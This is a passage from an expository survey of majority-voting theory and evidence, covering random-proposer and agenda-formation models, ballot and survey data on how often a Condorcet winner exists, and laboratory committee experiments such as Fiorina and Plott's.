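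Earlier proposers don't know who will make the last proposal. If 0.3 wins the second-to-last round, the final policy could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. If 0.5 wins, the last proposer can't change it, because nothing beats the median. Proposing *m* is therefore a form of insurance. With two rounds left and favourites spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected losses are:

| Proposer's favourite | Loss if *m* wins this round | Expected loss if the proposer's favourite wins this round |
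|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Even a proposer whose favourite policy is at the end of the line does better by proposing the median, *m*. When favourites are symmetric around *m*, the average final policy is *m* whichever point wins this round, so proposing any other point only adds risk.

With a lopsided distribution, the average can shift too. Let *s* be the proposer's favourite and *X* the final policy if some point other than *m* wins the second-to-last round. Compared with proposing *m*, the proposer's extra expected loss is

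E[(*X* − *m*)²] − 2(*s* − *m*) × E[*X* − *m*].

The first term is the loss from uncertainty, which always favours proposing *m*. The second reduces the loss if the average final policy lies on the proposer's side of the median. Suppose most favourites are near 0.9, with a thin tail down to 0. A proposer at 0 dislikes 0.9 almost as much as 1, and so loses little if the final policy falls on the far side of the median. The proposer may then prefer to propose 0 and hope that the last proposer also comes from the tail.

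Gersbach and Valkanova show that if *m* is above 0.5, a lower threshold separates extreme proposers from the rest. In every round but the last, a proposer below the threshold proposes their own favourite if the current winner is also below the threshold. Everyone else proposes *m*. If *m* is below 0.5, the threshold is on the other side. For some distributions, the threshold is at the end of the line, and everyone proposes *m*.

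Since *m* stays once it has won, the group misses it only if every proposer in the first *T* − 1 rounds comes from the tail. If a share *F* of the members lies beyond the threshold, then

chance of adopting the Condorcet winner = 1 − *F*^(*T* − 1).

If a tenth of the members are that extreme, the chance is 90 percent with two rounds and 99 percent with three. The threshold can't lie beyond the median, so *F* is at most one half. With six rounds, the chance is therefore at least 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 96.9 percent, for every distribution the model allows.

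The October 2025 version of *Voting with Random Proposers* gives this formula for any initial status quo. The August 2026 version applies it only when the initial status quo also lies beyond the threshold, because otherwise the first proposer offers *m* and the chance is 100 percent. The later version also limits how lopsided the distribution can be relative to its spread.

Two rounds are certain to be enough if either the initial status quo or the first proposer's favourite is not in the extreme tail. They are also enough for every status quo and every proposer if, when *m* is at least 0.5,

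variance of the favourites ≥ *m*² − (mean favourite)²,

with the mirror-image condition when *m* is lower. For a proposer at 0, proposing *m* means a certain loss of *m*². Letting 0 win means an expected loss equal to the variance plus the squared mean. The condition says that even this proposer would choose *m*. It holds when the mean and median are close together compared with the spread. For example, one distribution in the paper has a median of about 0.69, a mean of 0.67 and a variance of 0.032, comfortably above the required 0.026.

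### Why truthful voters reach the same result

In every round, truthful and strategic voters choose the same winner. When someone proposes *m*, truthful voters adopt it because it is the Condorcet winner. Strategic voters compare the certainty of *m* with the range of results that might follow if it loses. The voters outside the extreme tail are a majority, and they all like *m* at least as much as that range, so *m* is adopted.

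In the other case, a proposer in the tail offers their own favourite against a status quo in the same tail. Suppose the tail is at the low end, and the two points are 0.1 and 0.2. Everyone from 0.2 upwards prefers 0.2 now and expects it to lead to final policies at least as good for them, because it rules out ending between 0.1 and 0.2. They too are a majority, so 0.2 wins either way.

The October 2025 version makes two stronger claims, that truthful voting is a weakly dominant strategy and that the procedure is strategy-proof. The August 2026 version drops both. Whether voters look ahead may change how they vote, but it doesn't change which proposal wins. This weaker claim is enough for a group that only wants to reach the Condorcet winner.

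The assumption of a very large electorate with a known median is a more serious limitation. Gersbach and Valkanova acknowledge that in a small committee, a proposal can reveal information about its author and the location of the median, so the exact results may not hold.

Small committees with a few fixed options can also lack the threat that makes proposers moderate. Suppose the budget board uses the procedure for two rounds with L in force, and everyone knows everyone's ranking. A first proposer who likes L best need not fear that H will replace it, because L beats H. This member leaves L in force, because the last proposer will then either keep L or replace it with M, and the member prefers that chance of keeping L to getting M for certain. The other five members propose M in the first round. The board therefore fails to adopt M only if both proposers are among the four members who like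 L best, which happens with probability (4/9)², or about 20 percent.

### Choosing between proposing and voting

*Propose or Vote* (Gersbach 2025) lets each member of a group choose between applying to make a proposal and keeping their vote. If one member applies, the group adopts that member's proposal without a vote. If two or more members, but not all, apply, the group draws two of their proposals at random, and the members who kept their votes choose between them. If nobody applies, the group adopts a randomly chosen member's favourite. If everybody applies, it adopts one of the proposals at random.

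Suppose five members have favourites of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and all of them know where the others stand. In equilibrium, only the member at 30 makes a proposal, and the group adopts 30. If this member voted instead, there would be no proposals, and the group would pick one of the five favourites at random. Nobody else gains by proposing. If the member at 10 proposed 25, for instance, the members at 40 and 50 would outvote the member at 20, and 30 would still win.

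No other member can be the only proposer in equilibrium. If only the member at 20 applied, the member at 30 could apply too and propose 30, which would win with the votes of the members at 40 and 50. Gersbach also rules out equilibria with exactly two proposers when the number of members is odd. He uses further conditions to rule out larger groups of proposers in the 2025 version, but states in the January 2026 version (Gersbach 2026) that the equilibrium is unique for an odd number of members.

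An even number of members can lead to a worse result. If four members have favourites of 1, 2, 8 and 9, there is one equilibrium in which the middle two propose 2 and 8, and each proposal has an even chance of winning. In another, the extreme two propose 1 and 9, the middle two split their votes, and a coin toss decides. If losses equal squared distance, the member at 1 then has an expected loss of 32. Withdrawing would make 9 certain, for a loss of 64, and winning outright would require proposing about 7, for a loss of 36. Neither extreme member therefore gains by withdrawing or moderating their proposal. This second equilibrium disappears if an artificial voter is added to break ties and the winner of each vote faces the remaining proposals in turn.

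Gersbach knows of no existing procedure with these rules, although some legislatures separate the two rights in part. Delegates from US territories, for example, can introduce bills in the House of Representatives but can't vote on their final passage. The theory also relies on the strong assumption that all participants agree on which of them is the median. If the member at 30 wrongly thought that someone else was the median and would propose, the group could end up choosing at random.

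### Agendas built before voting

In most committees, several members can both make proposals and vote. In many legislatures, members list their proposals before voting on any of them. David Austen-Smith's *Sophisticated Sincerity* (1987) is an early model of this process under the amendment procedure. As Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) describe the model in *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, each member can add one proposal, in a fixed or random order. Members offer proposals that could defeat the previous winner in a truthful vote, so someone watching the votes may be unable to tell whether members are voting truthfully or strategically.

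In a model like this, the Condorcet winner must be adopted if a majority of the members each have a turn to propose and may propose anything. Suppose some other proposal, w, were adopted. A majority prefers the Condorcet winner to w, and any two majorities share at least one member, so at least one member with a turn to propose prefers the Condorcet winner. That member would have added it to the agenda, because strategic voters adopt the Condorcet winner under any binary agenda that includes it. So w could not have been adopted.

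On the budget board, this means that any five members are enough. The four who like L best are not enough, because when H is in force they can put L on the agenda and leave M out.

The order of turns is often unclear in practice, so Dutta and colleagues do not specify one. In their model, anyone can extend the agenda at any time. An agenda can stop growing only if no member prefers the result of some longer agenda that could follow it in equilibrium. They prove that if the group's voting rule selects a Condorcet winner whenever the agenda contains one, every equilibrium agenda leads to the overall Condorcet winner. If an agenda doesn't include that proposal, a majority would prefer the result of adding it, so the agenda cannot stop growing.

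The successive procedure with truthful voters doesn't meet the condition on the voting rule, so adding the Condorcet winner to the list may not be enough there.

Members also have to consider what others might add. Suppose the three voters for whom x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x start with x as the status quo and vote truthfully on the newest proposals first. If voter 3, who likes z best, added z, it would beat x if nothing else were added. But voter 1, who likes x best, would respond by adding y, which would beat z and then lose to x. Voter 3 therefore gains nothing by adding z. An earlier definition by Miller, Grofman and Feld (1990) did not account for such responses and depended only on whether someone would gain if their addition were the last.

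This defence works only when there is no Condorcet winner, because once a Condorcet winner is on the agenda, nobody can defeat it by adding another proposal. If there is no Condorcet winner and strategic voters use the amendment procedure, every equilibrium agenda leads to a member of the Banks set.

Dutta and colleagues point out that elections differ from votes on bills because candidates can decline to stand. Any member who likes a bill can propose it, but a candidate who would beat every rival may have their own reasons not to run.

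### Proposals made as voting proceeds

In other bodies, members can make new proposals after seeing how earlier ones fared. According to Bernheim and colleagues, once four amendments are pending, the US Congress must vote before taking further proposals. In their model, members take turns proposing policies in an order that everyone knows. The group votes on each proposal immediately against the current policy, and the policy in force after the last round takes effect.

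With one round, the model is the same as the take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the Condorcet winner can lose. With more rounds, the Condorcet winner must be adopted if a majority of the members get a turn to propose, or if at least one proposer likes it best. This holds whatever the initial status quo is.

The three voters who all rank c second show how this works. Suppose voter 3, whose ranking is z, c, x, y, makes the last proposal. The final result depends on which policy is in force by then:

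| In force before the last round | Final result |
|---|---|
| x | z |
| y | c |
| z | z |
| c | c |

If voter 3 were the only proposer and x the status quo, the result would be z. If voter 2 also has a turn, just before voter 3, the final result can only be z or c, and voters 1 and 2 prefer c. Voter 2 therefore proposes c, a second choice, to avoid z. The proposal passes, and voter 3 can't replace it. Giving both turns to voter 3 would not have led to c, because voter 3 would have aimed for z both times.

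The general proof relies on the fact that a Condorcet winner, once in force, survives to the end. Every proposer can therefore get a result at least as good for them as the Condorcet winner, since they could propose it and a majority would vote for it. If the group ended with something else, everyone who had a turn to propose would have to prefer that result to the Condorcet winner. That is impossible if the proposers form a majority or if one of them likes the Condorcet winner best.

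Giving more people a turn can have the opposite effect when there is no Condorcet winner. Bernheim and colleagues consider members who each have a project that benefits only them but costs everyone. Suppose there are five members, project 5 is the most expensive, and any three members would gain from a package of just their own projects. Member 5 makes the last proposal. If no projects are in force by then, member 5 proposes project 5 and the two cheapest projects, which wins a majority. In every case, the final package includes project 5 and at most two others.

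Suppose no projects are in force at the start and member 4 proposes in the second-to-last round. Member 4's own project cannot survive the last round, so member 4 wants the cheapest possible result and proposes project 5 alone. Members 3, 4 and 5 vote for it because, if it fails, they will have to pay for projects 1, 2 and 5. The group adopts project 5, although everyone except member 5 would have preferred no projects.

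Project 5 alone beats every other package that could survive the last round, so the same theorem applies even though it is not a Condorcet winner among all possible packages. Bernheim and colleagues prove that in groups of five or more, the last proposer gets this result whenever more than a bare majority have a turn, or the last proposer has more than one turn.

The outcome here depends on when proposals are made. If member 5 had to commit to proposing project 5 alone before the voting began, members 1 to 4 could safely reject it both times and keep the status quo. In a similar example with strategic voters, Dutta and colleagues find that an agenda built in advance leads to a package of the cheapest projects for a bare majority, provided that package beats doing nothing. So the two kinds of model agree when there is a Condorcet winner that enough people can propose, but can differ sharply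 when there isn't one.

### Bargaining without a fixed last round

The advantage of the last proposer depends on everyone knowing which round is the last. Anesi and Seidmann's *Bargaining over an Endogenous Agenda* (2011) removes the fixed deadline. Proposers take turns offering changes to the current policy, and a new round begins whenever a change passes. The policy takes effect only when every proposer has had a chance to change it and none has succeeded.

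They look for equilibria in which members' plans depend on the current policy and on who has yet to propose, but not on how the group got there. The policies that can last then form what they call a weakly stable set. If there are no ties, no policy in the set beats another, and every policy outside it loses to one inside. For one policy to beat another in this sense, the majority that prefers it must include a proposer, since otherwise nobody would suggest the change.

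If a majority of the members can propose, every majority includes at least one proposer. The majority that prefers a Condorcet winner to another policy therefore includes someone who can propose it, so the winner beats every other policy in this sense too. It is the only policy in the set, because nothing beats it and it beats everything else. The group therefore adopts it from any starting point.

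With fewer proposers, the Condorcet winner may not be adopted even when there is no deadline. If only one member of the budget board can propose, and that member likes L best, either L or M can stay in place once adopted. The five members who prefer M to L have no way to put M to a vote. Starting from H, the proposer chooses L.

The result for the five members with projects changes when there is no deadline. According to Anesi and Seidmann, the only policy that can last then consists of projects for a bare majority. The last proposer's project might not be among them, because that member has no final offer to exploit.

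### Policies that take effect while bargaining continues

In all these models, members care only about the final policy, so a long wait does not make them worse off. But an annual budget affects people while it is in force, even if the group replaces it the next year.

Suppose the budget board starts with H, picks a member at random each year to make one proposal, and puts the winner into effect. If members care only about the coming year, each proposer offers their favorite of the budgets that would pass. From L, the board moves to M with probability 5/9 each year. From H, it moves directly to M with probability 2/9 and to L with probability 4/9. The board eventually adopts M and then keeps it, but this takes 2.7 votes on average. The delay harms members who dislike L or H, and that harm would not appear in a model based only on the final policy.

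Members who also care about later rounds might vote against a good policy now because of what it would lead to. Anesi and Seidmann compare their model with one in which each round's policy takes effect and members add up the benefits over time, giving less weight to later rounds. If there are finitely many policies and no ties, every equilibrium of their model is also an equilibrium of the other when members are patient enough. With infinitely many policies or with ties, this holds only approximately.

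Sufficiently patient members can therefore still settle on the Condorcet winner when policies take effect each period, provided enough of them can propose. But they may not always do so, because the second model may have other equilibria. Anesi and Seidmann report that Anesi had found an example in which a legislature could choose policies outside any stable set, in an earlier model with randomly chosen proposers and benefits in every period.

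## Ballot data on how often a Condorcet winner exists

The guarantees described so far apply only when some proposal beats every rival, so their practical value depends on how often that happens. The simplest theory suggests that a Condorcet winner is often missing when there are many proposals, but ballots from real elections almost always produce one.

### When every ranking is equally likely

In the simplest model, called *impartial culture*, each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the others. Three voters and three proposals give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle occurs if one voter holds x-y-z, another y-z-x and the third z-x-y, which can happen in six ways. The three rankings that make the reverse cycle can also be held in six ways, and no other combination produces a cycle. The chance of a cycle is therefore 12/216, or 5.6 percent.

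With a very large number of voters, the chance rises to 8.8 percent. Any one proposal, x, has an even chance of beating y and an even chance of beating z. The two results are linked, because two-thirds of voters rank x either above both rivals or below both. The two margins therefore have a correlation of 1/3, and the chance that x wins both comparisons is

1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.304.

Each of the three proposals has a 0.304 probability of beating both rivals. At most one can beat both, so the probability that a Condorcet winner exists is 3 × 0.304, or about 91.2 percent.

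More proposals make a Condorcet winner less likely. Simulations with 25 voters give these figures:

| Proposals | Chance that there is no Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.4% |
| 4 | 16.6% |
| 5 | 24.2% |
| 7 | 35.7% |
| 10 | 47.5% |

*Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard 2014) describes how calculations of this kind influenced the political scientist William Riker. Riker argued that cycles are almost universal, and that we usually miss them because we lack reliable information about people's rankings.

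But impartial culture gives both options an even chance in every comparison, however many people vote. In a real electorate, some options are more popular than others. When many people vote, even a slight lead in popularity almost always decides the comparison. If each of 10,000 voters independently has a 52 percent chance of preferring x to y, then y wins only about once in 30,000 elections. A cycle is then likely only if the underlying leads form a cycle.

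Other assumptions give lower figures. In *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle*, Song (2021) compares several models for three candidates. If every possible division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely, the chance of a cycle in a large electorate is 6.25 percent. In a model where voters' favourites follow a bell-shaped distribution and voters prefer nearby candidates, the chance falls towards zero as the electorate grows, because the candidate closest to the centre beats the others.

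### Proposals that differ in more than one way

Single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner when the options lie on a line, but budgets that set spending on both parks and roads lie on a plane. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that if the number of voters is odd and only one of them likes a certain point best, that point can beat all the others only if the remaining voters form pairs who want to move from it in exactly opposite directions. Moving one voter's favourite slightly can destroy this balance.

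There is no Condorcet winner when three voters, A, B and C, have favourites that form a triangle and each prefers whatever is closest to their own favourite. For any point off the line through A's and B's favourites, the nearest point on that line is closer to both favourites, so A and B, a majority, prefer it. The same holds for the other two pairs, so a Condorcet winner would have to lie on all three lines, which have no point in common.

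Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 what a chair could do with this. If voters prefer nearby points and no point is unbeatable, a series of majority votes can lead truthful voters from any point to any other. Suppose the favourite budgets for parks and roads are (120, 120) for A, (180, 120) for B and (150, 180) for C. The group starts near the middle of the triangle, and the chair proposes three changes:

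| Budget (parks, roads) | Adopted by | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (150, 140) | Starting point | 36.1 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| (150, 101) | A and B | 35.5 | 35.5 | 79.0 |
| (212, 132) | B and C | 92.8 | 34.2 | 78.4 |
| (76, 200) | A and C | 91.3 | 131.2 | 76.7 |

Each change brings two of the three voters slightly closer to their favourites, but after three votes all of the voters are much further away than when they started.

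This chair can propose any point on the plane, but voters in an election choose from a short list of candidates. A cycle that exists somewhere on the plane may therefore not include any of those candidates.

### Counts from ranked ballots

To look for a cycle, researchers need to know how voters compare every pair of options, but most elections record only first choices. Song reports that a 2014 review by Van Deemen counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4 percent, but the studies it drew on had no common way of treating indifferent voters. The rate may also be too high, because finding a cycle is more interesting to publish than finding none. In *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001) presented a cycle from a poll about who should be Denmark's prime minister, because nobody had yet documented one in a large electorate.

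Ranked ballots allow a more systematic search. Most of them come from instant-runoff elections, in which officials repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and transfer that candidate's ballots to the voters' next choices. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected 182 such elections and found a Condorcet winner in all but one. They left out elections in which a candidate won a majority of first choices. Such a candidate is always the Condorcet winner, so including those elections would have raised the share.

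Many voters rank only some of the candidates, and in 72 of the 182 elections the rules prevented voters from ranking every candidate. Graham-Squire and McCune treat all unranked candidates as tied for last place. A ballot that lists only one candidate therefore counts for that candidate against every other candidate, but does not count in comparisons among the others. Morton (2025), in *The Australian Vote*, describes the same convention for Australian two-candidate counts.

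This choice matters in close elections. The one American election in the data without a Condorcet winner is a 2021 Minneapolis city council race, where Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by fewer than 20. According to Graham-Squire and McCune's table, 822 voters ranked Gordon but neither of the other two. If those voters had preferred Arab to Worlobah by 421 to 401, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. Voters could rank only three of the five candidates, and *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) suggests that the cycle might have disappeared if they could have ranked all five.

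Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, provide the newest and largest counts:

| Data | Elections | With a Condorcet winner | Share | Average number of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 536 | 99.6% | 5 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 | 98.7% | 7 |
| Australia, 2015–2023 | 328 | 328 | 100% | 6 |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 16,425 | 73.6% | 9 (in polls with a winner) |

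Todd and Volić seem to treat unranked candidates as Graham-Squire and McCune do, since two of the three margins they report for the Minneapolis cycle are identical and the third is nearly so. The American data include 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. Across the first three rows, 1,920 of 1,936 elections (99.2 percent) have a Condorcet winner. The share is similar in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023), which found no Condorcet winner in 13 of 1,171 elections, most of them for several seats at once.

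The internet polls come from a free online voting service and are closer in size to a committee. Those with a Condorcet winner had 33 voters on average. Some polls without one have no cycle, because a tie can also prevent any option from beating all the others, and ties are common in small groups. In an earlier analysis of 10,354 polls, Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found cycles in 17 percent of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1 percent of those with at least 100, and 1.2 percent of those with at least 300.

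How often a Condorcet winner exists also depends on what is being ranked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports a Condorcet winner in 86 percent of its elections, which include sports results as well as votes. Another 8 percent have only a weak one, which no rival beats but at least one ties. Among rankings of cities, 37 percent have a Condorcet winner and 28 percent only a weak one.

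### Rankings reconstructed from surveys

Researchers can use surveys to study countries that do not use ranked ballots. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses post-election surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, with about 1,730 respondents each. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings, treating equal ratings as indifference.

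They found one cycle that prevented a Condorcet winner in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011, and none in the 212 parliamentary elections. To see how easily chance could produce a cycle, they redrew each sample at random 10,000 times. In Peru, about three-quarters of the redrawn samples had no cycle. When they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters, the Peruvian cycle disappeared from every redrawn sample. But weighting produced cycles in 11 percent of the redrawn samples for Croatia's 2007 election.

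If a respondent did not rate a party, Barbaro and Kurella first placed it last. They then gave it the median of the other respondents' ratings instead. This sometimes changed which party was the Condorcet winner but had little effect on how often cycles occurred.

Even narrow majorities rarely produced a cycle. In the Dutch sample from 2017, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would create a cycle, but the VVD would have to gain on D66 while losing ground to GroenLinks. Only 50 of the 938 respondents ranked GroenLinks above the VVD and the VVD above D66, the order that favours both changes.

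Barbaro and Kurella attribute the rarity of cycles to ideology. Their respondents generally gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on the left-right scale, and they seldom ranked the party in the middle last. Preferences were only roughly single-peaked, and in 83 percent of the elections, explaining the ratings took two or three dimensions. Evidently, preferences that vary along several dimensions do not make cycles common when voters choose among a few established parties.

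Song obtained similar results from 1,022 German surveys, in which respondents scored politicians from −5 to 5. Song compared each pair of politicians using only respondents who had scored both. Of the 181,579 possible groups of three politicians, 206 (0.11 percent) formed a cycle, including some with ties. The share of surveys with a cycle could be much higher, up to about a fifth, because each survey can contain many such groups (120 if it covers ten politicians). Many of those cycles may not rule out a Condorcet winner, because one politician can still beat every rival when less popular politicians form a cycle.

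An election without a cycle can still lack a Condorcet winner. Barbaro and Kurella cite Desai and Kalandrakis, who studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that most had no party that strictly beat all the others, although every election had at least one party that no other party beat.

### Why votes on bills may be different

Most of this evidence comes from elections for office, and votes on bills might produce more cycles for several reasons. One is the number of voters. Chance differences between voters are less likely to average out in a committee of nine than in a large electorate. Even a big parliament can behave like a small committee if its parties vote as blocs, because three such parties, none with a majority, are in effect three voters.

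Members can also write new proposals, whereas voters must choose among the candidates who stand. An opponent of a popular bill can draft an amendment to split its supporters. When the bill divides a fixed sum of money, some other division can always win a majority, as in the earlier example with three voters and ten units. Parties that stand for election over many years are also easier to place on a left-right scale than the clauses of a bill that combines unrelated projects.

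On the other hand, parliaments often vote on only two or three versions of a bill, and fewer options make cycles less likely. Election ballots can't show which effect is stronger. Researchers have reported cycles in particular legislatures, but they had to reconstruct the members' preferences from incomplete records.

### Burlington's mayor in two voting orders

In 2009, Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by instant runoff. Once officials had eliminated the weaker candidates, three remained: Bob Kiss of the Progressive Party, the Democrat Andy Montroll and the Republican Kurt Wright. Graham-Squire and McCune give the ballots at that stage:

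| Listed first | Listed second | Ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Kiss | Montroll | 2,043 |
| Kiss | Wright | 371 |
| Kiss | Nobody | 568 |
| Montroll | Kiss | 1,332 |
| Montroll | Wright | 767 |
| Montroll | Nobody | 455 |
| Wright | Kiss | 495 |
| Wright | Montroll | 1,513 |
| Wright | Nobody | 1,289 |

Wright had 3,297 first choices, Kiss 2,982 and Montroll 2,554. Montroll was therefore the next to go, and Kiss beat Wright in the last round. But the same ballots make Montroll the Condorcet winner, so Montroll would have won a series of pairwise votes in any order. The school board election in Oakland, California, in 2022 shows the contrast with a cycle, using Todd and Volić's margins:

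| Election | First vote | Second vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burlington | Kiss beats Wright, 4,314–4,064 | Montroll beats Kiss, 4,067–3,477 | Montroll |
| Burlington | Montroll beats Wright, 4,597–3,668 | Montroll beats Kiss, 4,067–3,477 | Montroll |
| Oakland | Hutchinson beats Resnick by 299 | Manigo beats Hutchinson by 46 | Manigo |
| Oakland | Resnick beats Manigo by 557 | Hutchinson beats Resnick by 299 | Hutchinson |

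Complete ballots would probably not have changed the pairwise result in Burlington. Montroll led Kiss by 590 votes, and the 1,289 voters who listed only Wright expressed no preference between the two. Kiss would have needed about 73 percent of those voters to overtake Montroll. Wright voters who did list a second choice preferred Montroll to Kiss by about three to one.

The successive procedure could still have elected Kiss. If voters had first been asked to accept or reject Montroll, and had truthfully accepted only their favourite, Montroll would have received 2,554 of 8,833 votes and been rejected. The choice would then have been between Kiss and Wright, as in the actual last round, which Kiss won.

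### How often a chair or a few voters could change the result

Bredereck and colleagues used real-world voting data to test how easily someone could change the outcome of the amendment and successive procedures. They first asked whether a chair could make a chosen proposal win by changing the voting order, assuming everyone votes truthfully.

Under the amendment procedure, a chair can order the agenda to make a chosen proposal win only if that proposal is in the top cycle, so the chair cannot change the outcome when there is a Condorcet winner. Under the successive procedure, Bredereck and colleagues build the order from back to front. They put the chosen proposal last, then repeatedly add to the front any proposal that no majority prefers to everything already on the list. They stop when the list is complete or no remaining proposal can be added.

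In Burlington, a chair who favoured Kiss would put Kiss last and Wright just before Kiss, since Wright loses to Kiss. Montroll beats Kiss, but only 2,554 voters prefer Montroll to both of the others, so Montroll can go first. A chair who favoured Wright would have no candidate to put just before Wright, because Montroll and Kiss both beat Wright.

Burlington seems to be unusual. Bredereck and colleagues found that a chair could very rarely succeed in their data. We would expect this for the amendment procedure, given the high share of elections with a Condorcet winner. The finding is more informative for the successive procedure, because truthful voters can reject a Condorcet winner under that procedure.

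They also calculated how many voters a group would need to add to make its chosen proposal win, if the added voters could submit any ranking and everyone else voted truthfully. On average, the group had to contain more than half the voters. However, adding voters is different from having existing voters misreport their preferences, because a voter who switches sides shifts the margin twice as much as a new voter does.

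An average can also hide close contests. On the budget board, two new members who support L would be enough to defeat M.

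## Laboratory experiments with voting committees

A committee can have a Condorcet winner and still fail to adopt it. To measure how often this happens, researchers need to know the members' preferences before they vote. In a laboratory, they can set these preferences by paying each participant an amount that depends on the group's decision. Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, credits Charles Plott with the idea of using such payments to study committees and voting rules.

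Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2018), in *Stopping rules for majority voting*, asked groups of five students to choose a point on a plane. Each student had a favourite point and earned

payment = $18 × e^(−*d*/55),

where *d* is the distance between that favourite and the group's choice. In one arrangement, A's favourite lay between B's and D's on one straight line and between C's and E's on another. If the group chose A's favourite, the members would earn these amounts:

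| Member | Distance from own favourite | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $18.00 |
| B | 18.4 | $12.89 |
| C | 14.6 | $13.81 |
| D | 47.0 | $7.66 |
| E | 131.0 | $1.66 |

This point is the Condorcet winner, even though E gets almost nothing from it. B and D want to move from it in opposite directions, as do C and E, which is the balance that Plott's 1967 result requires. Any move therefore leaves A and at least one member of each pair with less money, and these three are a majority of the five members.

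### Fiorina and Plott's committees

Morris Fiorina and Plott reported the first well-known test of this kind in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978). According to Palfrey, they formed 65 five-member committees, each of which chose a point from a fine grid on a blackboard. The experimenters left out labels such as "taxes" or "defence" so that participants would care only about the money.

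Each meeting started from a point that paid everyone badly. Any member could raise a hand to propose another point, and the group then voted between it and the current one. A member could move to adjourn at any time. If a majority agreed, the meeting ended and the last point adopted determined everyone's pay.

Fiorina and Plott used three sets of preferences:

| Preferences | Committees | Condorcet winner? | Committees that chose it exactly |
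|---|---|---|---|
| Series 1 | 40 | Yes | 7 |
| Series 2 | 10 | Yes | 3 |
| Series 3 | 15 | No | – |

In Fiorina and Plott's experiments, only 10 of the 50 committees that had a Condorcet winner chose it exactly, but most of the others came close. In Series 2, the Condorcet winner was the point (61, 69), and the average result was (60, 72). They compared 16 predictions of where committees would end up, and the Condorcet winner did best.

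Within Series 1, they also varied the payments and how freely members could talk. Neither change affected how often committees hit the exact point. But results were much less scattered when more money was at stake, and Fiorina and Plott took this as a warning about experiments in which participants have little reason to care.

In Series 3, the experimenters moved one member's favourite a short distance, which left the committee without a Condorcet winner. The results stayed in a small region, with less than half the variance of the low-payment committees in Series 1. By McKelvey's theorem, a chair could have led truthful voters almost anywhere without a Condorcet winner, and many people at the time took the theorem to mean that anything could happen.

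The theorem concerns what a chair with full control of the proposals could do, and these committees had no such chair. It also treats all majorities alike, regardless of size. In Series 3, only a bare majority of three could defeat the points in a small central area, while four or five members would gain by moving away from any point outside that area.

Later experiments mostly confirmed that committees end up near the Condorcet winner when there is one. Palfrey reports the same pattern in committees of 23 to 45 members and in committees that could change only one dimension of a proposal at a time.

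### Who may end the meeting

Dougherty and colleagues repeated two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements with 49 groups, changing only the rule for stopping. In some groups a majority had to agree to stop, in others voting ended after 15 minutes, and in the rest member E alone decided. A computer picked the proposer at random each round, and members could not talk. When there was a Condorcet winner, the average results were:

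| Who or what ends the voting | Distance from the Condorcet winner | Distance from E's favourite | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority | 7.7 | 134.9 | 7.8 |
| The clock | 22.6 | 131.7 | 11.7 |
| Member E | 52.7 | 80.0 | 32 |

One unusual group accounts for most of the distance in the second row. Without that group, the average is 4.4, so a deadline did not visibly worsen the results in the other groups.

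Once E had the power to stop, a majority could no longer settle on a point unless it included E, so any point on the line between A's and E's favourites was stable. Groups ended an average of 8.4 units from that line. A result 80 units from E's favourite paid E about $4.20, compared with $1.55 at 134.9 units.

E, the chair, gained from having power over when the meeting ended, but chairs who held out for more rounds did no better than those who stopped early. In one group, E got a favourable point adopted in the first round and kept the meeting going, but the others moved to a point near A's favourite in the next round. E still would not stop, and the experimenters had to end the meeting after 60 rounds.

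The other arrangement had no Condorcet winner, because A's favourite had been moved 15 units. Groups that stopped by majority vote still ended an average of 16.1 units from its old position. Much of that average comes from one group, which unanimously adopted a distant point in the first round. Its members described the result as fair.

Plott and Kormendi had found a similar effect of procedure in 1982, using committees in which one member could block any proposal. Every point between the Condorcet winner and that member's favourite was therefore stable, and the committees' choices matched the prediction. In both experiments, a prediction based only on members' preferences would have been wrong.

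### Near misses and fair outcomes

A majority may stop short of a point that would pay all of its members more because the gains can be tiny. Suppose a group in Dougherty and colleagues' experiment has reached a point 7.7 units from the Condorcet winner, in the direction of C's favourite. A, D and E would all earn more at the Condorcet winner, but D would gain only 32 cents and E only 22, so either of them might prefer to go home.

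Salant and Goodstein built a theory on this idea in 1990, assuming that members ignore gains below some threshold. A proposal is then stable unless a majority would gain more than the threshold from the same alternative. With a threshold of 25 cents, E would ignore the gain from the move just described, so A, D and E would no longer form a majority against the point. Doubling all the payments would raise E's gain to 43 cents and restore the majority, which fits Fiorina and Plott's finding that higher payments reduced the scatter.

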